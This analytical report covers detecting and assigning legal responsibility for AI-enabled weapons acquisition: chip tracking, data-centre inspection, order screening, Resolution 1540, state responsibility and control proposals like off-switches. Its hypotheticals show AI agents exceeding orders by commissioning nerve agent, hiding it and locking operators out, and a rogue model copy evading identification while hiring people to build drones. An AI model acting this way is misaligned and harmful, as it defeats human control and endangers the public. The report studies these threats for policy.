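| Confidence-building measures | What governments choose to tell each other | Little effect on trade; some loss of military secrecy | Ready once governments agree |

A chip can help prove its location by replying to a coded message from a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays.

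Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Buyers may distrust it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips, which the company denied installing.

The main weakness of chip tracking as a way to detect hidden weapons production is that AI design work may need very few chips. On the estimates in the previous section, about 50 H100 chips could run a thousand copies of a human-level AI, so a register of millions of chips would have to be extremely accurate to show that enough were missing to run a design team. The register would also not cover the small processors inside drones. Tracking is therefore better suited to finding large diversions of chips, which the American licensing rules are meant to prevent.

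Data-centre inspectors could use methods from missile treaties. From 1988, American inspectors at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring what enters and leaves data centres in a similar way. It rates this as highly feasible, with less than two years needed to prepare, because data centres already have fences and cameras. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside and point them at the chips.

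Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let a technical body limit the connections between chips so that inspectors could tell whether the chips were running an existing model or training a large new one. If the inspectors still could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off, which could be very expensive for a company with lawful customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspections that cover only the largest clusters and are designed to protect trade secrets.

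The strongest objection is that a weapons maker may not need to train a model. Using an existing model to design a drone is the kind of work the draft treaty would permit, and it could look much like ordinary engineering. Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring the computing power used for military AI, but they have not yet tested their idea that computing power is a better guide to risk in military AI than in civilian AI. Inspecting data centres may help enforce limits on the most capable models, but it is unlikely to expose a drone workshop.

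### Suspicious orders and automated factories

Sellers may notice signs of hidden production that inspectors of chips and data centres would miss. European Union law already requires sellers of certain ingredients for explosives to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Governments could extend this requirement to large orders of drone parts.

Screening customers is difficult because so many of them are innocent. Suppose 50,000 customers buy drone parts in bulk each year and five of them are secretly making weapons. If a screening program flags four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, police will receive about 504 reports, only four of them about real weapons makers. These numbers are invented, but banks face the same problem. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023.

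Better data could reduce false alarms. For example, an order for motors is more suspicious if the same customer recently tried to buy an ingredient for explosives. But somebody would have to combine records from many sellers to discover that, which would also expose the purchases of thousands of honest businesses. A reporting duty seems reasonable for explosives but would be much harder to justify for every camera and battery.

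The owner of an automated factory might have to declare what it makes and let inspectors install cameras or read the machines' logs, much as nuclear operators do. Xinhua reports that the IAEA is working more closely with industry to design nuclear technology with inspections in mind. Factory designers could likewise build in tamper-resistant records. This would partly make up for the loss of human workers who might report a weapon.

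A yearly inspection would probably miss a factory that switches to weapons only at the last moment, as in Forethought's coup example. Continuous monitoring might detect the switch within hours, but it would help only if the authorities could still stop the machines. A government would also have to choose which factories to monitor, since many lawful ones already run with few people. Large plants that can make and repair their own robots would be a sensible place to start because they could expand production fastest.

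### What states could tell each other

Governments can reduce some suspicions without inspections by using *confidence-building measures*, which are exchanges of information or promises of openness rather than limits on weapons. Michael Horowitz and colleagues recommended such measures for military AI in 2020. For example, states could describe how they test autonomous weapons or warn each other before a large drone exercise.

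The Vienna Document, an agreement among European, North American and Central Asian states, requires 42 days' notice of exercises involving 9,000 or more soldiers. It also lets one state ask another to explain unusual military activity. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022 to ask about Russian forces near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded within two weeks.

A state can leave out what it most wants to hide, and military planners may fear that openness will reveal a weakness. Still, Russia's refusal to answer was useful evidence. These measures also need no new technology and may be easier to agree on than another inspection treaty like New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, which expired in February 2026. Armed groups and hidden AI projects would not report on themselves, but governments could use the same channels to warn each other about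 any they find.

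## Who is responsible when an AI system acquires a weapon, and what new rules are proposed?

Investigators may find a hidden weapons workshop without establishing who is responsible for it. If an AI system designed the weapons and ordered the parts, the people who made, owned or used that system may never have wanted any weapons. Criminal liability often depends on what a person knew or intended. A state's responsibility under international law depends on knowledge or intent less often, so a state may be responsible for a weapon when no individual is.

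### What Resolution 1540 forbids

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every UN member, whichever treaties it has joined. States may not give any support to non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using such weapons, and from attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts. They must also secure the materials used to make the weapons, through stock records, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

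The resolution also covers "means of delivery", but only missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry these weapons. It does not cover ordinary strike drones, hacking tools or autonomous weapons with conventional explosives.

Under Resolution 1540, the acquirer's motive does not matter. Datan (2005) notes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution does not rely on any definition of "terrorist". It defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities it covers.

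### Is an AI system an "entity"?

The resolution does not define "entity", and no UN body appears to have ruled on whether an AI system acting without orders counts as one. The two readings below are inferences from the text.

On a broad reading, an AI system can count as a non-state actor under the resolution. The resolution does not require a non-state actor to have legal personality, and many smuggling networks and armed groups have none. Its purpose is to keep these weapons away from anyone outside a state's lawful authority, which applies to software at least as strongly as to a cult.

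On a narrow reading, "individual or entity" means people and organisations, as it usually does in UN sanctions. States have to enforce their laws against non-state actors, and a court cannot summon or punish software, though it can punish the members of an unregistered armed group.

The narrow reading fits the 2004 wording better, but the choice between the two readings has limited effect. Anyone who carries nerve agent for an AI system is an individual, and therefore a non-state actor under either reading. States must also guard the ingredients no matter who is trying to get them. The readings differ most when no human knowingly helped, because only the broad reading would then require states to outlaw acquisition by the AI system itself.

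### What someone has to have known

Laws differ in how much they ask about anyone's state of mind.

| Rule | What it requires | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility for breaking a treaty | Usually no intent, unless the treaty asks about purpose | The state |
| A state's duty to prevent harm from its territory | Knew or should have known, and did too little | Officials |
| American civil penalty for an unlicensed export | No knowledge or intent | The exporting company |
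| American export crime | Acted wilfully | An employee or manager |
| American chemical weapons crime | Acted knowingly | Anyone who makes, acquires or keeps the weapon |
| Command responsibility for war crimes | Knew or should have known, and failed to act | A military commander |
| Negligence in English law | Failed to take reasonable care | A developer, owner or user |

None of these rules recognizes an AI system as having knowledge or intent. Prosecutors therefore have to find a person who had the required knowledge, and in some cases there may not be one.

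### When a state's own system exceeds its orders

Suppose an army tells an AI agent to restock a laboratory that tests gas masks, and the AI instead has a contractor make several tonnes of nerve agent, which nobody in the army asked for.

The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers generally treat as a statement of customary law, though they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaks one of its obligations. The conduct of any state organ, including an army, counts as the state's own (Article 4), even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions (Article 7).

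Two recent papers apply this to autonomous systems. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) concludes that the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried out the individual action. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) agrees and warns against relying instead on Article 8, which concerns people acting under a state's direction or control. On this view, the AI agent is equipment the army used, so nobody has to prove that an officer controlled each order.

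Whether the army broke an international obligation depends on the weapon. If the AI agent had bought ordinary drones, the state would usually have broken no international rule, because it may own them. For nerve agent, the government could say that it only wanted to test masks, but several tonnes would be more than the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for that purpose. The state would therefore be in breach even if no human intended to have a weapon.

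A harder case is an AI system that hides the nerve agent and locks its operators out. Article 7 covers organs acting in an official capacity, and a soldier who steals rifles to sell them is acting privately. A government might argue that its software also acted privately. Courts should be slow to accept this argument, because a soldier has private interests, whereas the army chose the software, installed it and gave it access. Accepting the argument could also let a state escape responsibility by losing control of its software.

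Even if the argument succeeded, the state might still be responsible for what it did earlier. The Asser Institute's *New publication State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* summarises work by the lawyer Bérénice Boutin, who also examines a state's failure to make sure that AI complies with international law when developing or buying it.

Individuals are harder to hold responsible than states. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) argues that military AI causes conceptual problems mainly for individual responsibility. A commander can be guilty of subordinates' war crimes if he should have known of them, but *Democratic Accountability* notes that he may have no warning before a system working at machine speed causes harm. The International Criminal Court also cannot try someone merely for acquiring a weapon.

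### When a company's agent obtains controlled goods

Suppose an AI agent at an American engineering firm buys controlled missile parts and ships them to a workshop abroad without a licence. The firm is not a state organ, so the United States would be responsible for the shipment itself only if the firm was acting on US instructions or under US direction or control.

International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over an armed group to be responsible for its acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and equipped, because nobody had shown that it directed or enforced them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" of an organised armed group as enough. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) prefers the tribunal's test for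 AI, because opaque software and weaker human control make explicit direction extremely difficult to prove.

The tribunal's test would help if a state armed a militia with autonomous weapons. It would do little about an engineering firm, which is not an armed group, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt the test in 2007. A complaint would more likely be based on the government's own failures, such as not enforcing its export laws.

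Under American law the firm is the exporter, and officials can impose a civil penalty without proving that anyone at the firm knew of the shipment. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and carries up to 20 years in prison. John Reece Roth, the Tennessee professor who shared restricted drone data with foreign students, appealed his conviction. The court held that he had to know his conduct was unlawful, but did not have to know that the data were on the Munitions List.

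An engineer who read the AI agent's logs and let it continue might meet that standard, as might a manager who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided checking. If nobody noticed, prosecutors would struggle to convict the company, because American courts normally convict companies for what their human employees and agents did.

Legal scholars call this problem the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied to learning machines in 2004. *Operational Agency* (2026) attributes the gap to the law treating everything as either a person or a tool. It proposes a legal fiction that would help courts trace blame from an AI system's conduct to the people behind it. That could expose a careless developer, but it could not show that anyone knew what the system was doing if nobody did.

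In 2017 a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. In the resulting contract dispute, *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's Court of Appeal asked in 2020 what the programmer had known, and found that he had not known of any mistake by the other side. This approach works for a program that does only what its code specifies, but the developer of a learning system may know much less about what it will do.

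### Who pays for the damage?

Civil claims depend less on knowledge. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on accidental harm caused by AI. According to Freshfields, it concluded that English law can generally deal with such harm without special liability rules. Courts would divide responsibility among the people and companies involved. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input.

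*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the statement did not settle how to treat agents that act alone over many steps, or how to divide blame when several AI systems contribute to the same damage. A weapons purchase could raise both questions if one company's agent placed the order and another's approved it. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the statement alongside the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In that case, the victim at least knew whose agents they were.

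Civil law also takes effect late, because a weapon in a warehouse has not yet injured anyone who could sue. A small firm may be unable to pay for the harm the weapon later causes. Even so, the threat of a claim can make developers and their insurers more careful beforehand.

### When a copy has no known operator

Suppose a copy of a model runs on a rented server under a false name and hires people to assemble drones, and nobody can tell who started it or whether anyone did.

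A state can be responsible for the copy's conduct as its own only if it has some link to the copy. But a state may have a duty to act if the server or the drones are on its territory. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and did not warn the ships. A government could likewise be held responsible if it learned of the drone workshop and left it alone, and the drones then attacked a neighbour. It would probably have broken no duty if it could not reasonably have known about the workshop.

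The hosting company might also become liable if it keeps the server running after a warning. The developer's liability depends on how the copy got out. If thieves took the weights, a court could ask whether the developer guarded them with reasonable care. If the developer lawfully published them, a claimant would have to show that publishing them was careless, which is much harder.

Police can stop the work even if there is no one to prosecute. They can seize illegal explosives, and American civil forfeiture cases name the property as the defendant. Seizure removes the weapons, but it doesn't punish or deter anyone if the AI copy has no owner.

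### Who would have to follow the new rules?

| Rules | Who has to act | Route affected |
|---|---|---|
| Extending Resolution 1540 | All UN members and, through their laws, people and companies | Illicit purchase and covert manufacture by non-state actors |
| Oversight of weapons work and divided control of military AI | AI companies, robot makers, armed forces and governments | Covert manufacture, and seizure of an army's own weapons |
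| Keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors | AI companies, chip suppliers and governments | Theft of models, illicit purchase of chips, and weapons-making with AI help |
| Existing frontier-AI laws | Developers of the largest models | None directly, but they can expose dangerous models and lost control |

### Extending Resolution 1540

Beatrice Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that Resolution 1540 does not cover AI-enabled weapons and that non-state groups can get them much more easily than nuclear or chemical weapons. She proposes that the Security Council either amend the resolution to include AI-enabled weapons and require national laws on them, or pass a separate resolution on emerging technologies. An amendment would build on duties states already understand, while a new resolution could address software, cloud computing and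 private AI companies from the start.

The main objection is political. Nicolini expects technologically advanced states to resist an amendment, and says a new resolution could take years to negotiate. Any permanent member could veto either, including the United States and Russia, which opposed binding negotiations on autonomous weapons in November. She argues that the existing resolution will become increasingly irrelevant without reform. A narrower text may have a better chance, since even great powers that want autonomous weapons have reason to keep them from armed groups.

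Her definition would need narrowing too. It includes any weapon or system that relies on AI for targeting, navigation, surveillance or analysis, which could cover much modern military equipment and some camera drones. Her main example, the disputed Kargu-2 attack in Libya, is also weak. She attributes it to militias, but the forces involved were allied with the UN-recognised government, so they may not have been non-state actors as the resolution defines them.

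Nicolini also says that AI cannot count as "related materials", the items that states must already control. This seems too sweeping, because the resolution's definition includes "technology" on national control lists that could help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. A government could therefore bring a model that does this under the existing duty by listing it. The United States, however, recently deleted its only control-list entry specifically for model weights. Nicolini is right that the resolution does not apply to drones with ordinary explosives.

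Neither remedy alone would resolve the question about "entities", because both would expand the list of weapons without changing the list of acquirers. The council could resolve it with a sentence requiring states to prevent acquisition whether or not a person directs it.

### Oversight of weapons work and divided control

Forethought proposes rules against coups that would also obstruct an AI system acting for itself. Private companies would need government supervision to use powerful AI for weapons research, and small groups of officials would need supervision from other parts of government. The same supervision would apply to factories that could quickly switch to making weapons, so the rules would cover the robot company in Forethought's coup example before it made any weapons.

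For autonomous weapons already in service, Forethought wants no one person to control enough of them to seize power. A general might be allowed to command large numbers only through human subordinates, or several officials might have to approve an order, which a court could veto. Each weapon would also have a remote off-switch that works even if the AI malfunctions. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

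Officers may object that extra approvals would slow decisions in battle. Forethought's scheme partly addresses this, because the number of people who must agree could rise with the importance of the decision. Off-switches involve a harder trade-off, since an enemy who gained control of them could disable an army. They also would not stop a copy of the AI running on hardware without an off-switch.

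A more serious objection is that a leader planning a coup could abolish the rules. Forethought replies that many such leaders are opportunists who would never try unless they already had the means, and that the government cannot change some protections, such as contract terms, on its own. The Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to other suppliers weakens the point about contracts. Statutory rules that involve legislators and courts would be harder to avoid. *Democratic Accountability* goes in this direction by proposing that legislatures receive notice of autonomous operations, since a state can meet its international obligations without informing its own parliament.

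Forethought is very uncertain about which rules would work best. Oversight of convertible factories looks most useful against hidden production, although regulators would need to understand the machines better than most do now.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry that AI able to do the work of expert hackers and virologists will spread to people who want to cause catastrophes. They propose controlling where powerful chips go, guarding model weights against theft, and building safeguards into the models. They also want AI agents to carry identification tied to a legal entity with humans behind it, and developers to be presumed liable.

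Chip controls miss small, specialised models. Gupta and Reddie write that Ukraine's army uses targeting models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Specialised data can also matter more than size. For example, researchers have assembled a public Chinese-origin collection of images for training software to find radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

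That is a serious gap for drones, but Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with hacking and biology, where the most capable general models may help an acquirer much more than small ones do. Protecting weights and testing safeguards also do not depend on counting chips. None of the three protections can do much about models already published.

A rogue AI copy could avoid registering for identification, just as it could avoid the company certificates that Arbel and colleagues propose. Identification would work only if shops and banks refused to serve AI agents without it.

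### What frontier-AI laws already require

Two laws in force by December 2026 put relevant duties on AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. As the law defines them, these include a model giving expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons, evading its developer's control, or doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be theft if a human did it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish certain employees who report serious risks.

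Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it may cover a general-purpose model but not a military system built on it.

Critics can fairly say that these laws would not stop an AI system from buying a weapon. They mostly require developers to assess, publish and report, and they apply to a few large companies rather than to whoever runs a downloaded copy of a model. The best reply is that they produce information that other laws need. For example, a developer that had reported its model evading control would struggle to argue in court later that nobody could have foreseen such behavior.
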